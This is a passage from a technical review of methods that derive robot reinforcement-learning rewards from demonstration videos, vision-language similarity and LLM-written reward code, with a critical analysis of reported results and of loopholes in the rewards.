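The minimum allows one point in a sequence to match several consecutive points in the other. Foot heights of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 have a distance of zero because the 0 in the first sequence can match both zeros in the second. DTW therefore compares the shape of a movement and largely ignores its tempo. The LLM receives one distance per joint, which can show that the hind feet match worse than the front ones, and uses these distances to revise the reward.

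Video2Reward picks the best candidate reward by a task metric rather than by the distances. The metric is velocity error for ANYmal and speed towards the target for the humanoid. A reward that makes ANYmal move exactly like the dog therefore ranks below one that makes it move more clumsily but follow its velocity commands slightly better.

On a scale where 0 matches a bare task reward and 1 matches the reward that experts wrote for the simulator, Video2Reward scored 1.003 on ANYmal and Eureka 0.729. On the humanoid the scores were 1.180 and 1.062. The improvement is thus 37.6% on ANYmal and 11.1% on the humanoid, though the paper's abstract gives only the larger figure. The DTW distances, where lower means closer to the clip, were:

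| Reward | ANYmal ambling | ANYmal running | Humanoid running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 26.4 | 64.1 | 8.7 |
| Eureka | 34.2 | 94.5 | 8.2 |
| Eureka, told to move like real dogs or humans | 44.7 | 130.4 | 8.3 |
| Video2Reward | 17.3 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

Asking for a natural gait in words made ANYmal's match worse, probably because the new wording replaced the instruction to follow set velocities.

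Zeng and colleagues also removed the distances from the feedback but kept the clip's coordinates in the prompt. ANYmal's ambling distance was then 20.4, so the coordinates alone account for most of the improvement over Eureka. The other result, 60.1, is labeled as the humanoid's, but the figures beside it match ANYmal's running results, so it probably belongs to ANYmal's running. If so, the distance feedback accounts for about half of the improvement in running.

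The same distance guides the revisions and measures how closely the final motion matches the demonstration. A fault that doesn't change this distance, such as a foot sliding along the ground at the right height, would affect neither the revisions nor the final score.

### Foot contacts and stored experience

Records of foot contact fill part of that gap. *SDS* (Stamatopoulou, Li and Kanoulas, 2024) uses them to teach a robot dog to trot, pace, bound and hop, each from one video. GPT-4o writes eight candidate rewards per round, and the simulator logs which feet touch the ground over 1,000 steps of each resulting policy. GPT-4o then scores each policy from 0 to 10 on several qualities, using a plot of these contacts and images of the robot and the animal with their joints marked. The choice of the best policy still depends on a VLM's judgment, but that judgment now draws on measured contacts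 as well as images.

In simulation, the contacts matched the demonstrated gait 100% of the time. The average fell to 19% without the plot and to 4% without the images of the robot. The trotting prompt printed in the paper's appendix mistakenly describes a pace, in which legs on the same side move together. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. The robot still learned to trot, and the plot may have helped to correct the error.

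Five rounds of eight candidates require up to 40 training runs per gait. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MA-ROESL*, cut this cost and also change which frames the VLM receives. Evenly spaced frames can miss part of a stride. In one clip of bounding, they caught the front legs in the air but not what the rear legs were doing. MA-ROESL ranks frames by optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel's content has moved since the previous frame:

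$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\lVert \mathbf{d}_k(i,j)\rVert$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the frame's width and height, and $\mathbf{d}_k(i,j)$ is the displacement at one pixel. The system keeps the frames with the highest averages and adds evenly spaced ones if it needs more. Because the average covers the whole frame, a panning camera also raises it, so the ranking may reflect the camera's motion more than the animal's.

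The saving in time comes from reusing experience. MA-ROESL first trains policies in the simulator on a batch of rewards and stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Of these, only the reward depends on the reward code. To test new code, the system recomputes the rewards of the stored steps and trains a policy on them without running the simulator. This offline training uses implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state by minimising

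$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

where $u$ is the value of a recorded action minus the estimate, and $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.7$, guessing too low costs more than twice as much as guessing too high. The estimate therefore moves towards the better recorded actions, and the method never has to guess the value of actions that nobody tried. GPT-4 Vision, which also writes the rewards, judges the resulting rollouts. The winning policy then trains further in the simulator on the winning reward.

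Average training time per gait fell from 14.49 hours with SDS to 4.54 hours (68.67%). The proportional reduction was largest for hopping, from 15.83 hours to 4.21, and smallest for trotting, from 16.83 to 6.15. A real Unitree Go2 robot reproduced all four gaits, and its DTW distances to the clips were lower. Wang and colleagues tested the frame selection and the new training procedure only together, so it is unclear which one made the motion more like the clips.

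Only this final evaluation uses DTW. During the search, the algorithm chooses the reward based on GPT-4 Vision's judgement. Offline training also makes some exploits harder to catch. If the code gives too much reward to a behaviour that no stored step contains, a policy that stays close to the stored data will not find it, and the rollout will look fine. The final stage then trains a policy on that reward without keeping it close to the stored data, and the published algorithm returns the result with no further check.

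Much also depends on which quantity a system measures. *E-SDS* (Yalcin, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) extends SDS to a simulated humanoid on rough ground. GPT-5 writes the reward code and receives measured velocity errors and counts of torso contact after each round. The whole process takes about 99 minutes per terrain. On stairs, the resulting robot walked down without its torso touching the ground. A version without terrain information kept falling but had a slightly higher exploration score, 11.1 against 10.9, because the score counts ground covered even when the robot is falling down the stairs. Selecting on exploration alone would therefore have favored the version that fell.

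Checking whether a robot keeps to its commanded speed has a similar weakness. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) trained some policies for a robot dog on rules that an LLM proposed and others on reward code that the LLM wrote directly. When the instructions prescribed no gait, one policy of each kind kept to the commanded speed in every trial. But at 0.3 metres per second, the robot still stepped at a fast cadence and bounced visibly under both policies.

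### GRACE and the search for a program

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses no visual judge. The method, which Apple first released in October 2025, scores a reward program by how well it separates an expert's behaviour from other behaviour. Its demonstrations are recorded states rather than pixels. For simulated robots, these states are lists of numbers. For BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, they are grids that give each object's type and colour, plus details such as which way the agent faces or whether a door is locked. For Android phones, they are structured text listing what is on the screen. The LLM sometimes also receives an image, but the reward program reads only the recorded state.

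GRACE has three phases. In the first, the LLM reads some trajectories from an expert and some from an agent acting at random, then writes an initial population of reward programs without needing a description of the task.

In the second phase, evolutionary search improves this population by repeatedly changing programs and keeping the best. The measure of quality is a fitness score adapted from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method that learns rewards as neural networks:

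$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp(r(s))}{\exp(r(s)) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

$S_e$ contains the expert's states and $S_n$ the negative examples. $D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that a state came from the expert, and it rises with the reward. Suppose the policy gives its action a probability of 0.5. A program that gives a reward of 2 to an expert state and −2 to a negative one has $D_r$ values of 0.94 and 0.21, and a fitness of about −0.3. A program that swaps the two rewards has a fitness of about −4.3. The fitness cannot exceed zero, so the "fitness of 1.0" in the paper's results must be a different measure. Sapora and colleagues describe it as meaning that every expert state receives a higher reward than every negative one.

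GRACE chooses programs to revise with probability proportional to $\exp(f(r))$, so it would pick the better program in this example about 55 times as often. The LLM receives the program's code, a sample of states that the program scores badly, and the rewards it gave them. The LLM can also write a debugging function to print other information. The search keeps the fittest programs and repeats for about 100 generations. Other systems change programs in more ways. For example, *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation without demonstrations, also has the LLM combine the strengths of two programs.

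An early version of one printed BabyAI program gave the full reward of 100 when no matching object was visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. It also gave 100 when the agent stood next to the object. A later revision gave no reward if none was visible, and required the agent to face the object.

### The agent's own rollouts as negative examples

The third phase trains an agent on the fittest program and adds its rollouts to the negative examples. The search then starts again. (PROGRESSOR makes a comparable correction to progress scores that it learns from video.)

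This exposes loopholes because training searches for behaviour that earns high reward, including behaviour that the first recordings never contained. An agent acting at random mostly moves aimlessly, so almost any program can distinguish it from an expert. Random data would miss the standing ant of the bi-level experiments, which earned 1 at every step for keeping its torso level. GRACE would label those states as negative, and the program's fitness would fall because it gives them high reward. The next prompt would then show the LLM those states and their rewards, without a VLM having to notice that the ant was not jumping.

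The procedure assumes that the agent's rollouts are worse than the expert's. Once the agent performs the task equally well, the same states appear in both sets, and no program can tell them apart. GRACE revises the reward only when fitness on the new rollouts is low, but fitness is also low when the agent has succeeded. The LLM then receives good behaviour labelled as errors, and may respond by rewarding some accidental habit of the expert. The negative examples also accumulate, so a success mislabelled as a failure stays in the data.

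In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Sapora and colleagues added the agent's rollouts ten times per task. For BabyAI and Android, they used only the initial recordings. They do not report MuJoCo results without the added rollouts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### GRACE's results

The table gives average returns on four MuJoCo tasks. PPO with the true reward is the reference. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method, and the number after GAIL or AIRL is how many expert trajectories the method received.

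| Task | PPO, true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE did best among the imitation methods on Hopper and Ant. On Walker, its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 600) that its lead over AIRL means little. On the humanoid, GAIL and AIRL with 200 trajectories clearly beat it and slightly outperformed PPO. Sapora and colleagues suspect the LLM struggles to reason about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Each task took about 2,000 model calls on average. The open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as GPT-4o, so the calls need not be expensive.

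GRACE matched or beat GAIL on all 20 BabyAI levels, although it used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. With one reward for all the tasks, GRACE's agent succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for PPO with the true reward. But GAIL's reward model was a small VLM that took images as input, while GRACE's programs received the exact grid, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from writing the reward as code.

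In some mazes, GRACE outperformed PPO trained on the true reward, which the agent receives only when it succeeds. When the task was to open a door at a described location, GRACE succeeded every time and PPO succeeded 39% of the time. A reward program can also give the agent credit for getting closer to the goal, which helps it reach its first success. When an agent still learned poorly from a correct program, GRACE prompted the LLM with complete expert trajectories to write a reward that rises steadily along them.

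On a task where the agent has to open two doors in a set order, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order. The search treated only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration as expert behaviour, and in that state both doors are open whichever was opened first. On a new sorting task, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. No agent solved that task under any method. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the agent's own rollouts would fix such errors, which is plausible, but they didn't use those rollouts on BabyAI.

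The Android test covered three tasks in a clock app, with 8 to 12 demonstrations each. The results appear only as an averaged training curve, so they are weak evidence about phones in general. The printed reward for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more as the correct digits appear, and 100 for an exact match, even if the timer is not running. This is a loophole only if the user wanted the timer started. The negative examples came from other apps, such as the calendar, so they could not settle the question, but a person reading the code can do so quickly.

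### What readable code requires

The printed MuJoCo reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is much harder to check. It refers to the robot's state only by number, as in `state[0]` and `state[5]`. One line adds twice the smaller of 0 and `state[0]`, and its comment calls this a bonus for negative values. But when `state[0]` is −0.5, the line adds −1, which is a penalty. With the other lines that use the same variable, the total contribution is

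$$-2.5\,|x| \ \text{ if } x<0, \qquad -2x \ \text{ if } x \ge 0$$

The reward is therefore highest at zero and penalizes negative values slightly more than positive ones, the reverse of the comment. The same mistake affects `state[1]`. The program probably works because it also adds three times `state[5]` when that value is positive, and `state[5]` is the robot's forward speed in the simulator's usual ordering. Neither the fitness score nor the search corrected the mistake, because the program separated the recordings well enough. Code is easier to inspect than a neural network only if the reader knows what the variables mean and does the arithmetic.

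*MimicAgent* (2026) argues that LLM-written rewards are brittle and that example motions are easier to write. Its LLM therefore writes code for the path of a robot's body and feet instead of reward code, and standard imitation training teaches the robot to follow that path.

All of these programs need variables that describe the scene. A simulator supplies joint angles, contacts and object positions directly, but a camera in a kitchen supplies only images. To reward a clean table, a program first needs a variable for cleanliness computed from those images.

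Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, tried to generate programs that work directly on pixels. GPT-4 took an image of the start and one of the goal, split the task into steps and wrote code to detect each step. In a simple maze, the code identified the agent as a red shape with three corners and the key as a yellow shape with more than four. A checking program ran the code on 2 expert trajectories and 100 random ones. Every step had to register as complete in the expert trajectories and only rarely in the random ones, or GPT-4 had to try again. GPT-4 failed 11 times before it wrote code that could find a blue letter M.

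The rewards sped up learning in mazes and in simulated pushing tasks, but shadows, overlapping objects and similar colours confused the detectors. Completion checks can also give false positives. The maze code, for example, counts the key as collected when it disappears from the image, so anything that covered the key would trigger the check. Random trajectories would rarely reveal this flaw. Sapora and colleagues propose letting reward programs call trained object detectors instead, which would let the programs work on camera images but would also carry each detector's errors into the reward.

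### Thresholds from successful robots

Even with the right variables, a program needs the right numbers, and a video of a person doesn't contain a robot's tolerances. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the numbers from successful trajectories of the robot, so it needs a robot that can already do the task. A VLM first extracts the order of events from the video, such as a cube moving towards a goal, reaching it and coming to rest. It writes these as formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements over time, and leaves every number blank. The system then fits the thresholds and time limits to 70% of the trajectories and drops any formula that more than about a tenth of the remaining trajectories violate.

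Each formula has a margin that is positive when the robot satisfies the formula, and the margins of short formulas provide a reward at every step. The long sequence gives a separate reward once for each new stage, so moving a cube in and out of the goal can't earn the stage reward twice, though the stepwise reward has no such limit. On four simulated tasks, the robot succeeded at some point in 85.8% of attempts and was still successful at the end in 67.0%. The corresponding rates were 81.5% and 59.5% with the simulator's own detailed reward, and 65.0% and 42.3% with reward code that an LLM wrote from text.

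The worst result came from standing a peg upright. The benchmark accepts a peg that the gripper still holds, while the formulas from the video also require the robot to let go, which is closer to what a person would want. The robot got the peg upright in 59% of attempts, but it was left standing in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues traced this to the fitted tolerance for "upright", which was 15.9 degrees, although the peg tips over at 11.8. A peg released at 14 degrees is within the tolerance by 1.9 degrees, so it counts as upright while it falls.

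The check on held-out trajectories could not catch this error. It removes only rules that successful robots break, so it keeps rules that successful and failing robots both satisfy. Recordings of falling pegs, used the way GRACE uses its negative examples, might have exposed the error.

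## Scoring an agent by its similarity to one demonstration video

A reward program needs measured variables, such as the tilt of a peg. Similarity rewards avoid this by comparing the embeddings of whole videos. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with an existing network and a single demonstration, so only the agent needed training. Later papers still use this early system as a baseline.

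### From two videos to one number

RoboCLIP's encoder, S3D, was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text descriptions. Training placed each clip's embedding near that of its description, so videos of similar activities tend to have similar embeddings even when the people, lighting and camera angles differ. HowTo100M contains no footage of robots handling objects, so Sontakke and colleagues were relying on S3D to generalize to robot arms as it does to unfamiliar people.

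During an episode, the system stores 128 camera images. At the end it keeps 32 of them, the clip length S3D expects, and encodes them as a vector $z_v$. The demonstration goes through the same encoder and becomes $z_d$. In an episode that ends at step $T$, the reward is

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \neq T \\ z_d \cdot z_v & t = T \end{cases}$$

The scalar product $z_d \cdot z_v$ multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds up the results. Suppose embeddings had only three entries, for how prominently a drawer appears, how much pulling motion there is, and how far the drawer opens. (Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which rarely have a readable meaning.)

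| Video | Embedding | Scalar product with the demonstration | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | (3, 2, 1) | 14 | 1.00 |
| Rollout that opens the drawer | (2, 1, 1) | 9 | 0.98 |
| Rollout that pulls at the air beside the handle | (3, 2, 0) | 13 | 0.96 |

The scalar product gives the rollout that misses the handle a higher reward than the successful one, because the failed rollout copies the approach and the pull exactly and has a longer vector. Cosine similarity divides the scalar product by the lengths of both vectors, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The successful rollout then scores higher, but only slightly, because the open drawer is one of several features and neither formula gives it extra weight.

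The agent also has to work out from a single number which of its 128 steps mattered, whereas a progress score would give it feedback throughout the episode.

### Results with robot, human and animated videos

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP in two simulators. A robot arm handles objects on a table in Metaworld and operates kitchen fittings in Franka Kitchen. They compared RoboCLIP with GAIL and AIRL, which also received one demonstration per task, but as exact simulator states instead of pixels.

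In Franka Kitchen, each demonstration showed the same robot moving a kettle, opening a sliding cabinet, or opening a hinged cabinet. RoboCLIP's agents learned all three tasks, while the baselines mostly failed to interact with the objects. For Metaworld, the demonstrations were animated clips of a hand pushing a red button and opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. RoboCLIP's agents earned roughly two to three times as much true reward as the baselines on the matching robot tasks. The encoder also accepts text, and agents trained with prompts such as "robot closing green drawer" beat the baselines by similar margins on three tasks.

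These margins are partly due to the baselines, which perform poorly with one demonstration. In the GRACE experiments, GAIL did far better with 200 expert trajectories than with 10. RoboCLIP's agents also struggled on harder tasks, such as opening a faucet or pushing a coffee cup, where the arm sometimes approached the object but did not complete the task. Further training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions raised the reward by about 200%.

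The agents also copied mannerisms. The demonstration for the hinged cabinet included a twirl of the wrist. The trained arm missed the handle but still twirled, and it opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Copying mannerisms would help if the aim were to run like the man on the beach in the bi-level experiments, but when the task is to open a cabinet, part of the reward goes to an irrelevant movement.

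Using two or four demonstrations gave worse results than using one. Summing the scalar products with several demonstrations is the same as taking one scalar product with the sum of their embeddings. If two demonstrations show different ways to open a cabinet, the sum of their embeddings may not resemble the embedding of any video in which the cabinet opens.

The most serious weakness of these results is how the experimenters chose the final agent. They trained for a fixed number of steps and then picked the version with the highest true reward. If the similarity kept rising while the true reward collapsed, as in the cases that Skalse and colleagues cite, this procedure would have picked a version from before the collapse. The results therefore show that training produced a good policy, but not that the experimenters could have identified it using the similarity reward. Sontakke and colleagues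 acknowledge that on a real robot a person would have to monitor progress instead.

### A sentence in place of the video

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used text prompts with CLIP, an encoder for single images and text. Their method, VLM-RM, compares the embedding $\mathbf{s}$ of the current camera image with the embedding $\mathbf{g}$ of a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". With both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine similarity $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$. An optional baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", adds a third embedding $\mathbf{b}$ and changes the reward to

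$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. When $\alpha$ is 0, this equals the plain cosine similarity. When $\alpha$ is 1, only the position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" counts, which removes much of the irrelevant detail in the image. Even without the baseline prompt, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, with a success rate of 100% on each. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trajectories and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The scene had to look fairly realistic, since kneeling succeeded only 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours and camera. Model size mattered even more: the largest CLIP model taught the robot to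 kneel every time, and three smaller ones never did.

Rocamonde and colleagues chose their final agents by CLIP reward rather than true reward, so their test is stricter than RoboCLIP's, but a member of the team judged success from the videos. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the work, reports that preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, and that it disappeared with larger models. It leaves open how reliable such rewards would be under stronger optimisation.

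### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The main objection to similarity rewards is that an agent can score highly without doing the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using text instructions in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and escape through a door; Minigrid, where the player has to touch objects in a set order; and Crafter, a survival game. They used two reward models built on CLIP. Pixl2R scores the latest frame, and ELLM- scores a stretch of the trajectory. Because the games look nothing like photographs, they first fine-tuned the encoders on expert play, with 80,000 examples each for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

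They then took trajectories that matched their instructions and altered one side of each pair:

- They played the trajectory backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
- They joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side only.
- They joined two pairs and cut one side short, so that the agent had done only half of what the instruction asked, for example.

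All of these pairs should have scored low, but their similarity stayed high, even though the fine-tuning had included altered pairs like them as examples of mismatches.

The backwards test is the most relevant to RoboCLIP, because a video of a drawer opening, played backwards, shows a drawer closing. There is some evidence that S3D can distinguish opening from closing. Sontakke and colleagues collected ten videos for each of several Metaworld tasks and compared RoboCLIP's reward with the true reward under different text prompts. The correlation was always highest for the correct prompt, even though the prompts included both opening and closing the green drawer. But the test compared only different tasks and included no near misses, such as a hand pulling beside the handle.

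The errors also appeared during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected similarity reward across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 24.9 on a measure that combines success rates across subtasks. Adding rewards from Pixl2R lowered the score to 12.4, and adding rewards from ELLM- lowered it to 19.4. In Crafter, the reward models had 98% precision on test recordings (2% of the pairs they accepted were wrong), yet the score fell from 16.8 to 9.4 and 10.8. The instructions probably caused part of that drop, because they were a fixed list that did not tell the agent what to do when a zombie attacked.

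To separate the effect of false rewards from these other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with simulated reward models that read the player's exact position in Montezuma's Revenge. The agents in the table also received an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A larger area under the reward curve means faster learning.

| Reward for following instructions | Area under the reward curve | Agents that reached the exit |
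|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect: only at each target, in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards also given near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Instructions rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

With no instruction reward, every completed instruction is a false negative, yet the agent learned almost as fast as with perfect rewards. It did far worse with either kind of false positive than with no instruction reward. When it could earn instruction rewards in any order, it kept walking towards the exit to collect the last instruction's reward, without the key it needed to open the door. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward in total, but the agent rarely did so during training.

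Another experiment varied the amount of error in two simulated models. One omitted a given percentage of the correct rewards, and the other added small false rewards over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but a map has far more locations than targets, so the same percentage produced many more false rewards than omissions.

### Why false positives do more harm

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) had already found this asymmetry in a simpler test in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*. A robot arm learning to reach a target received a positive reward there and a negative one elsewhere. Lin and colleagues randomly flipped negative rewards to positive (false positives) in some runs, and positive rewards to negative (false negatives) in others. The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives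 increased.

Part of the reason is probably that an untrained agent rarely succeeds, so false positives can easily outnumber its real rewards. This can happen even when false positives and false negatives weaken the average signal equally. For example, if the reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, changing either 20% of the 1s to 0s or 20% of the 0s to 1s still leaves the average reward 0.8 higher at the target.

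An encoder's errors can do more damage than random flips because they repeat. If it gives a high score to a fall off a particular cliff, it will probably do so again, so the agent can learn to go there, and each visit reinforces the behavior. A repeated false negative doesn't draw the agent toward a failure in this way. As Lin and colleagues point out, an agent that gets no reward for one way of succeeding can still learn from another, though more slowly.

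Huang and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. They treat the extra reward as a guess $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still obtain from state $s$. A result from Cheng and colleagues (2021) then limits the error this guess introduces:

$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right)$$

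Here $V^*$ is the most reward obtainable from a state, $\tilde V^*$ is the same quantity once the guess is part of the reward, and $\beta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that is lower when training relies more on the guess. Guesses that are too low increase the first sum, which covers states the best policy $\pi^*$ would visit. Guesses that are too high increase the second, which covers states the agent itself visits, and a high guess draws it to those states more often. Errors far in the future also have much more weight in the second sum than in the first. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an error at step 10 has a weight of about 0.002 in the first sum and 0.91 in the second. The formula gives only an upper limit, so learning could be slow, but the formula doesn't prove that it will be.

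Lin and colleagues responded to the asymmetry by eliminating false positives. Their reward is positive only when the camera image exactly matches the goal image. This almost never happens, so during training they relabel some attempts, treating the image the robot reached as the goal. On a simulated rope-pushing task, this worked nearly as well as the true reward. But agents trained on cosine similarity between learned embeddings found states that scored well without reaching the goal.

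### Paying once, and less for common signals

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, keeps the encoder but makes it harder to earn reward from it. For instruction $l$ and trajectory $\tau$, the reward is

$$r(\tau, l) = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\ 0\big)$$

The agent receives this reward only once per instruction, when the similarity first reaches the threshold $\hat q$, which about 90% of known correct pairs pass. The term $p(l)$ is the share of steps on which the instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. For example, if "climb the ladder" passed on 40% of steps, completing it earns a reward of 0.6. The threshold limits how many real successes the system misses, but an altered pair still passes if it scores as high as a correct one.

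With BiMI, Pixl2R's score in Minigrid rose from 12.4 to 37.5, and ELLM-'s rose from 19.4 to 33.6. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pixl2R gained only 14% and ELLM- only 4%. Scores in Crafter fell because survival requires repeated actions such as drinking, and BiMI gives smaller rewards for frequent actions.

Combining BiMI with an exploration bonus gave better results, but much of the improvement came from the bonus. In Minigrid, the bonus alone scored 55.5, and adding Pixl2R with BiMI raised this only to 57.7. In Crafter, adding them lowered the score from 19.7 to 11.0. The similarity reward clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267.

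### RoboCLIP as a baseline in 2026

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RoboCLIP with their own method, MVR, which learns from similarity scores for videos filmed from four sides. They gave RoboCLIP a newer encoder, replaced its demonstration video with a text prompt, and added its reward to the simulator's task reward. On ten tabletop tasks, RoboCLIP's average success rate was 51%, compared with 44% for the task reward alone and 54% for MVR. These differences are small given the five runs per task and the large variation between runs. On nine humanoid tasks, RoboCLIP did better than the task reward alone on four and worse on five.

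VLM-RM's image similarity did much worse on movement. When training a humanoid to run, it produced a return of 15, compared with 648 for the task reward alone and 501 for RoboCLIP. Luo and colleagues explain that similarity to a single image rewards the robot for returning to the pose that looks most like running, whereas running requires alternating between poses. Their comparison supports scoring videos instead of still images, but it does not test RoboCLIP's original use of a demonstration video.

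Like RoboCLIP, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives one reward at the end of each episode, but it uses a VLM to decide whether the task succeeded. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 robot reward models and describes a shift from pretrained encoders to judges trained on robot recordings that include failures and partly completed tasks. It argues that a success judge can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. RoboCLIP's encoder had no examples of failed robot attempts.

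## Learning a progress score from the order of video frames

A progress score gives feedback throughout an episode, unlike RoboCLIP, which gives a single reward per episode. A network needs labelled examples to learn such a score, and internet clips have no labels, but the order of their frames can serve as labels instead. In a video of someone opening a drawer, later frames generally show the task closer to completion than earlier ones, so a frame's position in the video is a rough measure of progress.

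### Time as a label

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, which appeared at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, pick three frames from a successful clip: a starting frame $i$, a goal frame $g$ and a frame $j$ between them. The progress label of frame $j$ is

$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

For example, a clip might have 11 frames, numbered 0 to 10, with a hand reaching the drawer's handle at frame 6 and then pulling. With frame 0 as the start and frame 10 as the goal, frame 3 gets the label 0.3 and frame 6 gets 0.6. With frame 2 as the start and frame 6 as the goal, frame 3 gets 0.25. The clip contains 165 such triplets of start, intermediate and goal frames, all labelled without human effort.

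The label measures elapsed time, which matches progress only if the work advances steadily. At frame 6 the drawer is still closed, yet the label is already 0.6. If the person had paused for ten frames with a hand on the handle, the label would have risen from 0.3 to 0.8 during the pause.

Using only the order of the frames avoids this problem. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, penalise a score for falling during a successful video but not for staying level. A constant score would also satisfy this rule, so they also require each video to match its own caption better than other captions. Training agents with the resulting score combined with a reward for success raised their average success rate on 25 simulated tasks from 58% to 78%. With a score learned only from footage of other robots, the rate was 63%.

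### How PROGRESSOR estimates progress

PROGRESSOR's network takes images of the start, the current moment and the goal. Its output is a normal distribution over progress, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training moves this distribution towards one centred on $\delta$, whose standard deviation is normally one frame's share of the interval (0.1 for the whole 11-frame clip). Ayalew and colleagues chose a distribution because cameras move and people repeat movements, so a single image can fit several moments of a video. The reward subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

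$$r = \mu - \alpha H$$

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows with $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. An estimate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.65, while an estimate of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives about 0.61. The agent gets slightly more reward in the state with the more certain estimate, even though the estimated progress there is less than half as high.

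The network learns from successful clips, in which every frame lies on the way to a goal. An untrained agent moves almost at random and produces images unlike any of these frames, such as a gripper waving beside a handle. No training example leads the network to give such images low scores, and if one happens to score high, reinforcement learning will steer the agent towards producing it.

Ayalew and colleagues respond by retraining the network while the agent learns. In a step they call push-back, they train the network to score images from the agent's own rollouts at $0.9\mu$, where $\mu$ is its current estimate. An estimate of 0.6 gets a target of 0.54, then 0.486, and would fall below 0.3 after seven such steps. Between these updates, the network still trains on the expert clips with their usual labels, which keeps the scores of expert-like images up.

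The more often the agent visits a state, the further that state's score falls, even if the score was correct. If an image appears equally often in the expert clips and the rollouts, the two updates balance when the estimate is $\delta/1.1$, or 91% of the label. If it appears nine times as often in the rollouts, they balance at $\delta/1.9$, or 53%. An agent that has learned to reach the goal and stay there could therefore lower its own reward. GRACE has the same weakness, since it also treats the agent's rollouts as worse than the expert's. *ProgAgent* (2026) reuses the idea of lowering scores on rollouts, but with a harsher target that has a mean of zero and high variance.

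### PROGRESSOR in simulation and on a robot arm

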